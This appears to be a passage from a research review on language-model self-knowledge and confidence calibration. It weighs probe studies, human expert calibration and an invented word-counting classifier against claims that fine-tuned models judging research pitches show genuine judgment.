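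The comparison is uneven because Qwen3-8B had access to the answers and may have used its own knowledge to identify some of the errors. But it shows how well another model can do without Phi-3-mini's activations or any record of its past performance. In a related experiment, removing the models' names from the training data lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the predictor learned therefore applied to models in general, and a high AUROC alone is poor evidence that a model has self-knowledge.

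Most of the recent tests on other kinds of behavior also found no advantage for self-prediction. In *Would this change your answer?*, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to judge claims about their own behavior, but neither judged claims about itself better than the other model did after the same training. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a record of their own measured behavior and predicted what they would do next, with an average correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 from the same records. However, Song and colleagues cite an earlier study by Binder and colleagues that found evidence of privileged access in larger models after fine-tuning.

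### Questions on which models disagree

If two models succeed and fail on mostly the same questions, one can predict the other's result from its own chances of success, which could hide any private information the other has. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones.

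The researchers used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They recorded each model's activations at the end of a question, before it answered, and trained probes on them to predict whether one of the models would answer correctly. A self-probe uses the activations of the model it predicts, and an external probe uses those of another model. On the full test sets, self-probes had no general advantage. Gemma's self-probe had a small advantage on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were usually also the best external source for predicting the other models, so they may contain better information about the questions.

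Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They didn't retrain the probes. On the three factual sets, the self-probe was significantly better in all nine combinations of model and question set. On the two mathematical sets it had no advantage. A later version of the experiment added the larger Qwen-3-32B as both a target and an observer. The table shows the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best external probe in that version:

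| Predicted model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.015 | −0.009 |

The first three columns cover factual questions, and nine of their twelve differences are statistically significant. Each difference is an average over the network's layers. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew toward the later ones, which would fit a model gradually retrieving facts from memory.

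This is the best evidence here for privileged information about correctness, but the effect is small. The published figures imply that the self-probes' AUROC on these factual questions was only about 0.49 to 0.57, so they barely separated right answers from wrong ones. With the best layer instead of the average, it was about 0.53 to 0.61.

The comparison also puts the observer at a disadvantage. On these questions the predicted model is right exactly when the observer is wrong, so any information in the observer's activations about its own success is misleading about the predicted model's success. Part of the difference may come from this rather than from useful information in the predicted model's activations. Under either explanation, activations must contain something specific to one model. But a user can't pick out these questions without already knowing which answers are right, and on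 ordinary test sets the difference mostly disappears.

Much of the information the probes used was not specific to one model. When the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance. Familiar names may explain much of a probe's success, just as fame explains much of stated confidence.

Ashuach et al. and Xiao et al. agree that self-prediction has little or no advantage across a full set of questions. They differ on whether that result is conclusive, because only Ashuach et al. tested the questions on which models disagree.

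### Facts that only one model has learned

Researchers can also teach a model facts that are too new for other models to know. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) did this with questions about fictional events. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of the questions, which raised its accuracy from 1% to 52%. Then they trained it to report whether it knew the answers to ordinary trivia questions. They tried many small random changes to its parameters and moved the parameters toward the changes that gave right answers and accurate reports.

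The reports were measured with *d*′, which compares how often the model outputs "yes, I know" when its answer is right and when it is wrong. A value of 0 means the two rates are the same. On the fictional questions, *d*′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although the model had never been trained to report on them. A model that outputs "yes" for 63% of its right answers and 37% of its wrong ones has a *d*′ of about 0.65. If confidence followed two normal distributions with equal spread, the increase would correspond to a rise in AUROC from about 0.56 to 0.68.

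The events didn't exist outside the dataset, so their general fame can't explain this result. Park and colleagues conclude that the model's reports depend on its internal states. A simpler explanation is that the model recognized the half of the questions it had trained on. Its right answers probably came mostly from that half, so recognition alone would produce a positive *d*′. The model would still be using information about its own history, but an observer with the list of training questions would have that information too. The researchers didn't test whether another model with the same training could predict the answers equally well.

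### Output consistency

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what models learn when they are trained to predict their own accuracy. They used multiple-choice questions, so they could calculate output consistency directly from the probabilities of the options:

$$C=1-\frac{H}{\ln M},\qquad H=-\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\ln p_j$$

*M* is the number of options, *p*ⱼ is the probability of option *j*, and *H* is the entropy, which is highest when all the options are equally likely. Consistency is 0 in that case and 1 when a single option has all the probability. In the example at the start of the report, the summary labeled "exceptional" with probability 0.92 has a consistency of 0.75, and the one labeled "fair" with probability 0.34 has a consistency of 0.03.

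Yax and colleagues define accuracy on a single question as the probability that the model gives the correct option. For the first summary, the model's accuracy is 0.92 if "exceptional" is correct and 0.05 if "strong" is correct, but its consistency is 0.75 in both cases. Accuracy and consistency therefore differ most when a model reliably chooses a wrong answer.

In Gong and colleagues' study, the probability of the chosen label measures how concentrated the model's output is, and anyone who can see the label probabilities can read it. The confidence gaps show that concentrated outputs were right more often, which label training can produce, but they can't show that a model has information about itself beyond its outputs.

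#### Training ten models to predict their accuracy

The researchers used ten small open models and five sets of questions. Two sets came from MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, with four or ten options per question. One came from MedMCQA, which has medical questions with four options. The other two contained arithmetic problems with four or ten options. The researchers split each set by topic, so a model trained on most medical subjects, for example, was tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin.

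For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the original model assigned to the correct option. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model, together with a probe on its final activations, to predict that probability before any answer was given. The copy could no longer answer questions itself.

Before training, the models' stated percentages had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test questions. After training, the correlation for the probes was 0.73. The researchers also switched from stated percentages to probes, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of training alone. A probe on the original models, trained on the same questions, would have been a closer baseline.

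#### Reliable errors with high confidence

On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high for questions the model reliably got right and also for many that it reliably got wrong. It never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, although the model's accuracy was close to zero on many questions. On the arithmetic test, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

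Yax and colleagues suspected that this depended on how similar the test was to the training. The arithmetic models had their test on easy multiplication after training on easy addition and subtraction and on harder multiplication, while the medical models faced new subjects. The researchers therefore tested every trained model on all five sets. A positive figure in the table means that confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency, and a negative one means the reverse:

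| Training questions | Test questions | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic or medical | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical | All five sets | −0.13 |

The arithmetic models' confidence followed their accuracy only on arithmetic. On other subjects it followed the consistency of their outputs, as the other models' confidence did on every subject. Similarly, the further an individual test question was in meaning from the nearest training questions, the closer confidence was to consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

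The two signals also appeared at different times. Early in training, confidence followed consistency on both training and test questions. Later, confidence matched accuracy almost perfectly on the academic and medical training questions, but it still followed consistency on the test questions. The models had learned how well they did on particular questions, and this didn't carry over to new topics.

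A probe at the end of the network could simply be reading the probabilities the model is about to output, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a probe halfway through. Confidence still followed consistency on academic and medical questions, but on arithmetic its advantage in following accuracy nearly vanished. The overall correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55.

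#### First-person and third-person knowledge

Yax and colleagues describe the use of output consistency as a form of first-person metacognition, because the model uses a property of its own internal state. This property is available for any question, which would explain why the method generalizes. They compare learning how accurate the model is on familiar topics to third-person knowledge, since an observer could learn the same thing from a record of the model's answers.

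One argument is that a model has direct access only to its own beliefs, not to the truth. It can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, and may be unable to tell them apart. If so, training a model to predict its accuracy can't teach it to recognize confident errors in general. A model whose confidence reflects only how firmly it holds a belief would usually have a positive confidence gap, because the answers it gives consistently are more often right, but it would still assign high confidence to its worst errors.

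First-person knowledge in this sense isn't necessarily privileged access. Anyone who can see the option probabilities can calculate output consistency from a single run of the model. An observer who sees only text would have to sample many answers, so a model that could report its consistency in one step might still meet Song and colleagues' definition, which takes into account the amount of computation needed. The experiment doesn't settle this, because it didn't test whether one model could predict another's consistency. It also covers only small models answering multiple-choice questions without written reasoning.

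### Transfer between confidence tasks

If a model had a single internal estimate of what it knows, learning to express that estimate in one way might help the model express it in another. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tested this on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. In one task, the model answered a question and stated its confidence as a number. In the other, it saw two questions and chose the one it judged itself more likely to answer correctly.

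The researchers sampled several answers to each training question and recorded how often the most common one appeared. For the first task, they converted this share into the accuracy of answers with similar shares. For the second, they trained the model to choose the question with the higher share. The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia.

On new mathematics questions, training on stated confidence reduced GPT-4.1-mini's ECE from 0.75 to 0.04 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.76. Its accuracy stayed about the same, so easier questions or better answers can't explain the improvement. The next table shows its AUROC for stated confidence on three sets of questions from outside the training subjects:

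| Question set | Before training | Trained on stated confidence | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training on stated confidence carried over to new subjects, but training on comparisons did not improve stated confidence. Training on stated confidence did not generally improve comparisons either, although the model became better at choosing which medical question it would get right. Training on both tasks gave the best AUROC on all three sets. It also reduced ECE from 0.23 to 0.15 on MetaMedQA and from 0.33 to 0.15 on LegalBench, but on TruthfulQA ECE was 0.10 before training and 0.13 afterwards.

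Joint training also helped Llama when it stated its confidence. But Llama was slightly worse at choosing the question with the more consistent answers after joint training than after training on comparisons alone (AUROC 0.66 versus 0.69).

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned the two tasks as separate routines, and that joint training encouraged them to share some information between tasks. It's also possible that the models had a common estimate all along but learned to express it in only one format. In either case, the training targets came from the agreement among a model's own answers. A larger gap after this training can therefore mean that the model has become better at reporting how consistent its answers are, but no better at detecting errors it makes every time. A developer who finds a large gap in stated percentages would need a separate test before relying on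 the model to choose which of two questions to pass to a person.

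## Calibration as a mark of expertise

Gong and colleagues infer from their models' confidence that the models have genuine judgment. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Experts are more confident when they are right than when they are guessing.
2. The fine-tuned models are also more confident when they are right, and their probabilities roughly match their accuracy.
3. Surface pattern matching would not produce confidence of this kind.
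4. Therefore, the fine-tuned models have genuine judgment.

The argument from likeness to experts also needs the claim about surface patterns, because well-placed confidence points to judgment only if systems without judgment rarely have it. Similarly, flu causes fever, but how strongly a fever points to flu depends on how common fever is among people who don't have flu.

The claim about the models is partly supported. All 24 had a positive confidence gap, but their calibration was uneven, and the tests were too small to measure it well. The claims about experts and about surface patterns are more doubtful.

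### Self-knowledge in human experts

Psychologists have often counted self-knowledge among the traits of experts. According to Feldon's *Expertise*, *The Nature of Expertise* (1988) covers fields as different as typewriting and medicine, and its overview chapter lists seven traits that most experts share, including "strong self-monitoring skills". Another is that experts represent a problem by its underlying principles, while novices tend to represent it by its surface features. This second trait is closer to what Gong and colleagues want to show about their models, but a confidence gap doesn't measure it.

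Chi (2006), one of the book's editors, later covered both the strengths and the shortcomings of experts in *Two Approaches to the Study of Experts' Characteristics*, citing several studies of poor self-knowledge. In one of them, Glenberg and Epstein (1987), in *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, asked students with varying amounts of course work in physics or music theory to read 16 texts from the two fields. The students rated their confidence that they could verify inferences from each text and were then tested on it. The more expertise students had in a field, the less closely their confidence matched their results within it, though their confidence was a good guide to their results across the two fields. Glenberg and Epstein suggest that students based their confidence on how they classified themselves, for example as physics people, instead of on how well they had understood each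 text.

In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) compared experts with nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident when they were right. But their resolution (how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones) was about as low as the nonexperts', and they were at least as confident as nonexperts when they were wrong. According to the John Templeton Foundation, which supported the research, the experts were less overconfident because they got more answers right.

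In an invented example, a nonexpert gets 50% of the questions right, with a mean confidence of 0.75 on right answers and 0.65 on wrong ones. The overall mean is 0.70, so the nonexpert is overconfident by 0.20. An expert gets 80% right, with means of 0.85 and 0.75, so the overall mean is 0.83, only 0.03 too high. Yet both have a confidence gap of 0.10, and the expert is more confident than the nonexpert when wrong.

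Skill at learning doesn't guarantee self-knowledge either. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* combined data on 2,406 people and found that better learners were slightly worse at predicting which items they would remember. They remembered more of the items they had expected to forget.

Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, conclude that human confidence also rests on indirect cues, such as how easy something feels to process, because people can't directly observe how good their knowledge is. These cues often work reasonably well. In a meta-analysis that the review cites, people's predictions of what they would remember correlated with their later performance at 0.75 when made some time after studying and at 0.42 when made immediately. However, physicians' assessments of their own skills predict their measured performance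 only weakly to moderately.

If experts must know when they are right, the editors in Gong and colleagues' study were not experts at this task. Neither their confidence nor their familiarity with the topic reliably distinguished their right labels from their wrong ones, and familiarity had a rank correlation of only 0.013 with correctness. Gong and colleagues could accept that, because they locate expertise in the field as a whole and not in any one reviewer. But then they can't also rely on a trait of individual experts to show that the models have expertise.

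### The role of feedback

Weather forecasters are the best-known example of well-calibrated experts. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed decades of research on how well people judge probabilities. A summary of the 1981 version, reproduced in Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023), calls forecasters "quite well calibrated" and notes that they typically have several years of experience assessing probabilities. They are also consistent. Feldon reports that when forecasters see the same information twice, their predictions correlate at 0.98, compared with 0.50 for pathologists and 0.40 for stockbrokers.

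Calibration varies widely across other professions. Researchers have found good calibration in bridge and horse racing, but poor calibration among clinical psychologists and judges of maize. When professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management gave ranges that they were 90% or 95% sure contained the right figure, the ranges typically contained it only 40% to 60% of the time. Experts on exchange rates made better predictions than well-informed novices, but their 90% ranges contained the right figure no more often.

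Feedback explains some of this variation. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the outcome the next day, and can do this hundreds of times a year. A physician may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong because, as Fraundorf and colleagues point out, the patient may recover anyway, go to another treatment center or die. Political forecasters wait a long time for results that are often open to interpretation. *Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) collected forecasts from 284 experts and found that they were overconfident and hardly more accurate than well-informed outsiders.

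Feedback doesn't always eliminate overconfidence. Chess players quickly learn the result of each game and have a numerical rating of their skill. Even so, Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* reports a study in which players overestimated themselves by 89 rating points. Under the standard rating formula, a player can expect to score about 37% against an opponent who is 89 points stronger.

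Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, argue that experience produces expertise only when feedback is immediate and accurate, which requires a predictable task. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, reach a similar conclusion, although they come from opposing schools of research on intuition. They would evaluate an intuitive judgment by asking how predictable the environment is and what opportunity the person had to learn about it, not how confident the person feels.

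By these standards, the fine-tuned models had much better conditions for learning than a journal editor, who seldom finds out what a rejected idea would have been worth. The models went through thousands of labeled pitches two or three times, and each batch of labels immediately corrected their probabilities. This supports Gong and colleagues, because it explains how a model could acquire a skill that individual experts lack. But the same corrections would calibrate a model that relied only on topic and vocabulary.

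### Neuroscientists and language models

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) measured how confident experts and models were on the same task. They took 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each with a different result. For example, they might replace "decreases" with "increases" but leave the background and methods unchanged. The task was to pick the original.

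The 171 human experts were right 63.4% of the time, and only 66.2% of the time when the researchers counted just the answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%. The researchers measured each model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts a text, on the two versions of each item. They took the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice and the difference in perplexity as its confidence. People rated their confidence on a slider from "lower" to "higher".

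Accuracy rose with confidence in the human experts and in all 15 models. Luo and colleagues call this calibration, but they only tested whether more confident answers were right more often, which is discrimination. Neither a slider position nor a difference in perplexity is a probability, so they couldn't have computed an ECE from either. The curve they fitted to the human answers implies about 51% accuracy at the bottom of the slider and about 73% at the top.

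These results support the claim that experts are right more often when they are more confident. They don't show that this pattern distinguishes experts from nonexperts, because the study included no nonexperts. The chat models were less accurate than their pretrained counterparts, but their confidence also rose with accuracy.

The models in the study also largely agreed with one another on which abstracts were difficult, with an average rank correlation of 0.75 between any two models. The correlation between a model and the human experts was only 0.15. The models probably relied on different features of the text than the experts did, even though confidence followed accuracy in both groups.

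Luo and colleagues removed parts of the text to find out what the models relied on. Accuracy fell sharply when the models were given only the sentences with the altered results, so the models must also have been using the background and methods. This is much better evidence against simple surface matching than the relation between confidence and accuracy is.

### A word counter with well-placed confidence

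Suppose a program sorts pitches into the four journal tiers by counting how often they contain words such as "theory" and "mechanism". It does nothing else. In this invented field, the four counts are equally common, and every 100 pitches with a given count divide among the tiers as follows:

| Count | Exceptional | Strong | Fair | Limited | Program's label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
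| 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 90 | limited | 0.90 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 45 | 5 | fair | 0.45 |
| 2 | 18 | 45 | 34 | 3 | strong | 0.45 |
| 3 or more | 70 | 12 | 16 | 2 | exceptional | 0.70 |

Log loss is lowest when the program gives each label the probability in the table. After enough training, it would therefore have a confidence of 0.90 on pitches with none of the words, and 90% of those labels would be right. Its calibration error would be zero apart from sampling error.

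The program would also have a clear confidence gap of 0.15. Of its 400 labels, 250 would be right, with a mean confidence of 0.68, and 150 would be wrong, with a mean of 0.53. The AUROC would be 0.71. Its accuracy of 62.5% and its confidence gap would both be slightly above the averages for Gong and colleagues' models. An editor who accepted only the quarter of labels with the highest confidence would find 90% of them right.

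Yet the program's answer doesn't depend on what a pitch is about, and would be the same if someone shuffled the words. The program shows a confidence gap because word count predicts the tier better for some pitches than for others. Any signal with that property can produce a gap under log loss.

The example shows that a confidence gap and a low ECE are weak evidence of whether a model is using genuine judgment or surface matching, although it doesn't show that real word counts predict journal tiers this well. Suppose someone starts out considering the two explanations equally likely, and expects to see a gap in 95% of cases with genuine judgment and 90% of cases with surface matching. Finding a gap should then raise the probability of genuine judgment only from 50% to 51%.

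### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about what causes the events. In their setting, a forecaster gives a probability of rain each day and then sees whether it rains. The weather can follow any pattern, including one an opponent has chosen to make the forecasts look bad.

The forecaster has to choose partly at random. If the opponent could work out each forecast in advance, they could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. When the choice is partly random, the opponent can know the forecaster's method but not the next forecast.

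One method uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The forecaster keeps a record of how often it rained after each one. If a forecast has an accurate record, she uses it. Otherwise, she looks for two neighboring forecasts with opposite errors. For example, it may have rained on more than 40% of the days when she said 40%, but on less than 50% of the days when she said 50%. Such a pair must exist, because it can't rain too rarely after forecasts of 0% or too often after forecasts of 100%.

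She then chooses between 40% and 50% at random. If it rains, choosing 50% improves the record for 50%, while choosing 40% worsens the record for 40%. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. With the right odds, the expected improvement and damage nearly cancel out whether or not it rains. Her total error therefore grows much more slowly than the number of days, and her average error shrinks to about the limit set by the spacing between the forecasts, which a finer scale lowers.

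Fine-tuned models on a fixed test set, by contrast, get no feedback on their answers, and their probabilities don't change during the test. They can be calibrated only if what they learned from the training pitches also holds for the test pitches. Foster and Vohra's theorem therefore doesn't explain the calibration of Gong and colleagues' models, which log loss explains better. But the theorem does refute the general idea that good calibration requires understanding the events.

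A confidence gap is harder to get without information. If a fair coin decides each day's weather, nothing the forecaster knows before the toss helps her predict the result. Whatever method she uses, her mean forecast will be the same on wet and dry days in the long run, so she will have no gap.

A forecaster needs information that separates some cases from others to have a lasting gap, so the gap is better evidence than ECE that a model has learned something useful about individual pitches. But the models' accuracy, far above the 25% expected from guessing, had already shown this, and the gap doesn't identify what they learned.

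### The case for genuine judgment

Gong and colleagues reply that surface cues can't explain their results because the untuned models were close to chance. These models had probably been trained on a lot of text about which journals are prestigious, so they should have been able to use any obvious cues. But the word counter would also be at chance before training, because it wouldn't yet have learned which counts go with which labels. The untuned models' poor results show that the link between pitches and tiers has to be learned, but that link could still be superficial.

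Gong and colleagues did find superficial cues that a model could use. In one version of the test, they told frontier models which journals belonged to each tier. In their written reasoning, the models often went through journals and matched the pitch to a group of them by style and topic. The researchers therefore left this version out of their main comparison. Having the lists didn't bring the frontier models close to the fine-tuned ones, so the cues that the frontier models could identify for themselves were not enough. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples may have taught the smaller models subtler cues of the same kind, or something closer to judgment.

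A similar objection applies to the evidence from GPT-5.5, which was severely overconfident. GPT-5.5 wasn't fine-tuned on the tier labels, so log loss had never adjusted its probabilities to this task. Its results show that calibrated confidence doesn't come automatically with general ability, but they don't show that the fine-tuned models acquired it through judgment.

Gong and colleagues also point out that different models learned much the same thing. The fine-tuned management models agreed with each other far more than human reviewers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.50 and 0.60 and the reviewers between 0.03 and 0.05. This is good evidence that the signal is in the data and doesn't depend on a particular model. But several models that only counted words would also agree with each other if they had the same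 training.

The results on pairs of pitches are harder to reconcile with the surface explanation. GPT-4.1 had learned only to label single pitches, yet after fine-tuning it was better at choosing the stronger of two. A program that had learned only which label to print for which words couldn't make that choice, so the model must have connected what it learned with its broader idea of a good pitch. Even so, it could have learned that certain topics are prestigious and used that in both tasks. The improvement was also small, because the model was already good at comparing pitches before fine-tuning.

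GPT-4.1 lost only about 6 percentage points of accuracy on the shortened pitches, which suggests that it didn't depend on the theoretical framing or the language of the contribution. This is the study's best evidence against reliance on wording, but it doesn't rule out reliance on topic, because even a shortened pitch has to include the topic.

GPT-4.1-nano had the best average calibration of the three models on full pitches, but when the format changed it fell to 33%, barely above its level before fine-tuning. Gong and colleagues report the confidence gap and ECE for GPT-4.1-nano and the two Qwen3 models, but not for GPT-4.1. Their evidence of calibrated confidence and of robustness therefore comes from different models.

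Human experts can fail in the same way, so this result doesn't prove that the smaller model lacked expertise. Feldon distinguishes routine experts, who do well under normal conditions, from adaptive experts, who can adjust when conditions change. Strong bridge players, for example, often perform poorly when the point values change. GPT-4.1-nano might be a routine expert on full pitches. That is a more modest claim than saying it has genuine judgment, and it would give an editor little reason to trust the model on anything but pitches in the familiar format.

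One can also defend the models without relying on confidence. Larrick and Feiler include superior, reproducible performance in their account of expertise, though they note that some researchers don't. Judged by performance, the fine-tuned management models did better than the editors at predicting journal tiers, whatever patterns they used. Luo and colleagues compare how language models learn to how scientists come to recognize patterns in their field after years of reading. Human judgment may consist largely of pattern matching too. It is then more useful to ask which patterns a model has learned and how far they hold, and its accuracy under changed conditions is better evidence of this than its confidence.

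### Confidence about a tier and confidence about an idea

Even a sound argument for expertise would show expertise only at predicting journal tiers, which are a proxy for the merit of an idea.

Suppose 70% of the articles in top-tier journals are based on excellent ideas, compared with 30% of the articles in other journals. If a calibrated model gives a pitch a 0.92 chance of belonging to the top tier, and the pitch contains no further information about merit, the chance that its idea is excellent is

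$$0.92\times0.7+0.08\times0.3\approx0.67$$

For a pitch with a 0.10 chance of belonging to the top tier, the same calculation gives 0.34. So a model could be perfectly calibrated about tiers and still mislead an editor who took its probabilities as judgments of merit. Here the probabilities would be too high for the first pitch and too low for the second. The real percentages are unknown because nobody has an independent measure of which ideas are excellent.

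The error could also be larger for some kinds of work than for others. If journals undervalue unusual ideas, the share of excellent ideas among low-tier articles will be higher for unusual work than for conventional work. To detect this, researchers would need another outcome, such as later judgments by people who don't know where the article appeared.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

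The most direct control would be a simple classifier trained only on surface features, namely the length of each pitch and the words in it. Researchers could use the same training examples and log loss, then measure its accuracy, AUROC, gap and ECE on the same test. If it performed nearly as well as the language models, judgment would explain little of their performance. If it stayed near chance, the claim that surface matching can't produce such confidence would be much stronger. A second version could use only the topic, since topic may reveal the tier even when style doesn't. Gong and colleagues have released the test pitches but only summaries of the training data, so an outside team would have to build a new training set.

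The result will probably be intermediate. Researchers could then check whether the language model's confidence adds any information to the simple classifier's. They would group pitches to which the simple classifier gives similar probabilities and compute the language model's AUROC within each group. A value near 0.5 would mean that the language model's confidence distinguishes right labels from wrong ones only through information already in the word counts.

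The same method could control for difficulty by comparing pitches that have the same predicted label, come from the same area of a field, and are about equally hard for other models. The existing tests are too small for this. In a group of 50 pitches with 30 correct labels, chance alone would often produce an AUROC as high as 0.6, and only values of about 0.67 or more would be statistically significant. With 500 pitches in the same proportions, about 0.55 would be enough.

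Luo and colleagues' altered abstracts suggest a way to test whether a model responds to the idea itself. Experts could rewrite a pitch so that its central question becomes trivial or already has a well-known answer, while keeping its topic, length and vocabulary nearly the same. They could also rewrite it in a plainer style without changing the idea. A model that judges ideas should lower its rating after the first change and keep it after the second, while a model that only counts words would do nearly the opposite. Journal tiers don't provide correct answers for the rewritten pitches, so experts would need to confirm that each change had the intended effect.

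Tests on new formats and periods would also be more informative if researchers measured confidence as well as accuracy. On full management pitches, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy and ECE imply a mean confidence between 0.48 and 0.67. If that confidence stayed the same on the shortened pitches, where its accuracy was 0.33, its ECE would be at least 0.15 and possibly more than 0.30. If its confidence fell with its accuracy, the model would behave more like a reviewer who can say "I'm guessing". Similarly, the model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 labeled too many recent pitches "exceptional", and researchers could check whether it was less confident in those labels than in its others.

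Whether the models have self-knowledge is a separate question, which the comparison with an outside predictor described earlier would test. A model could show no self-knowledge on that test and still judge pitches well.
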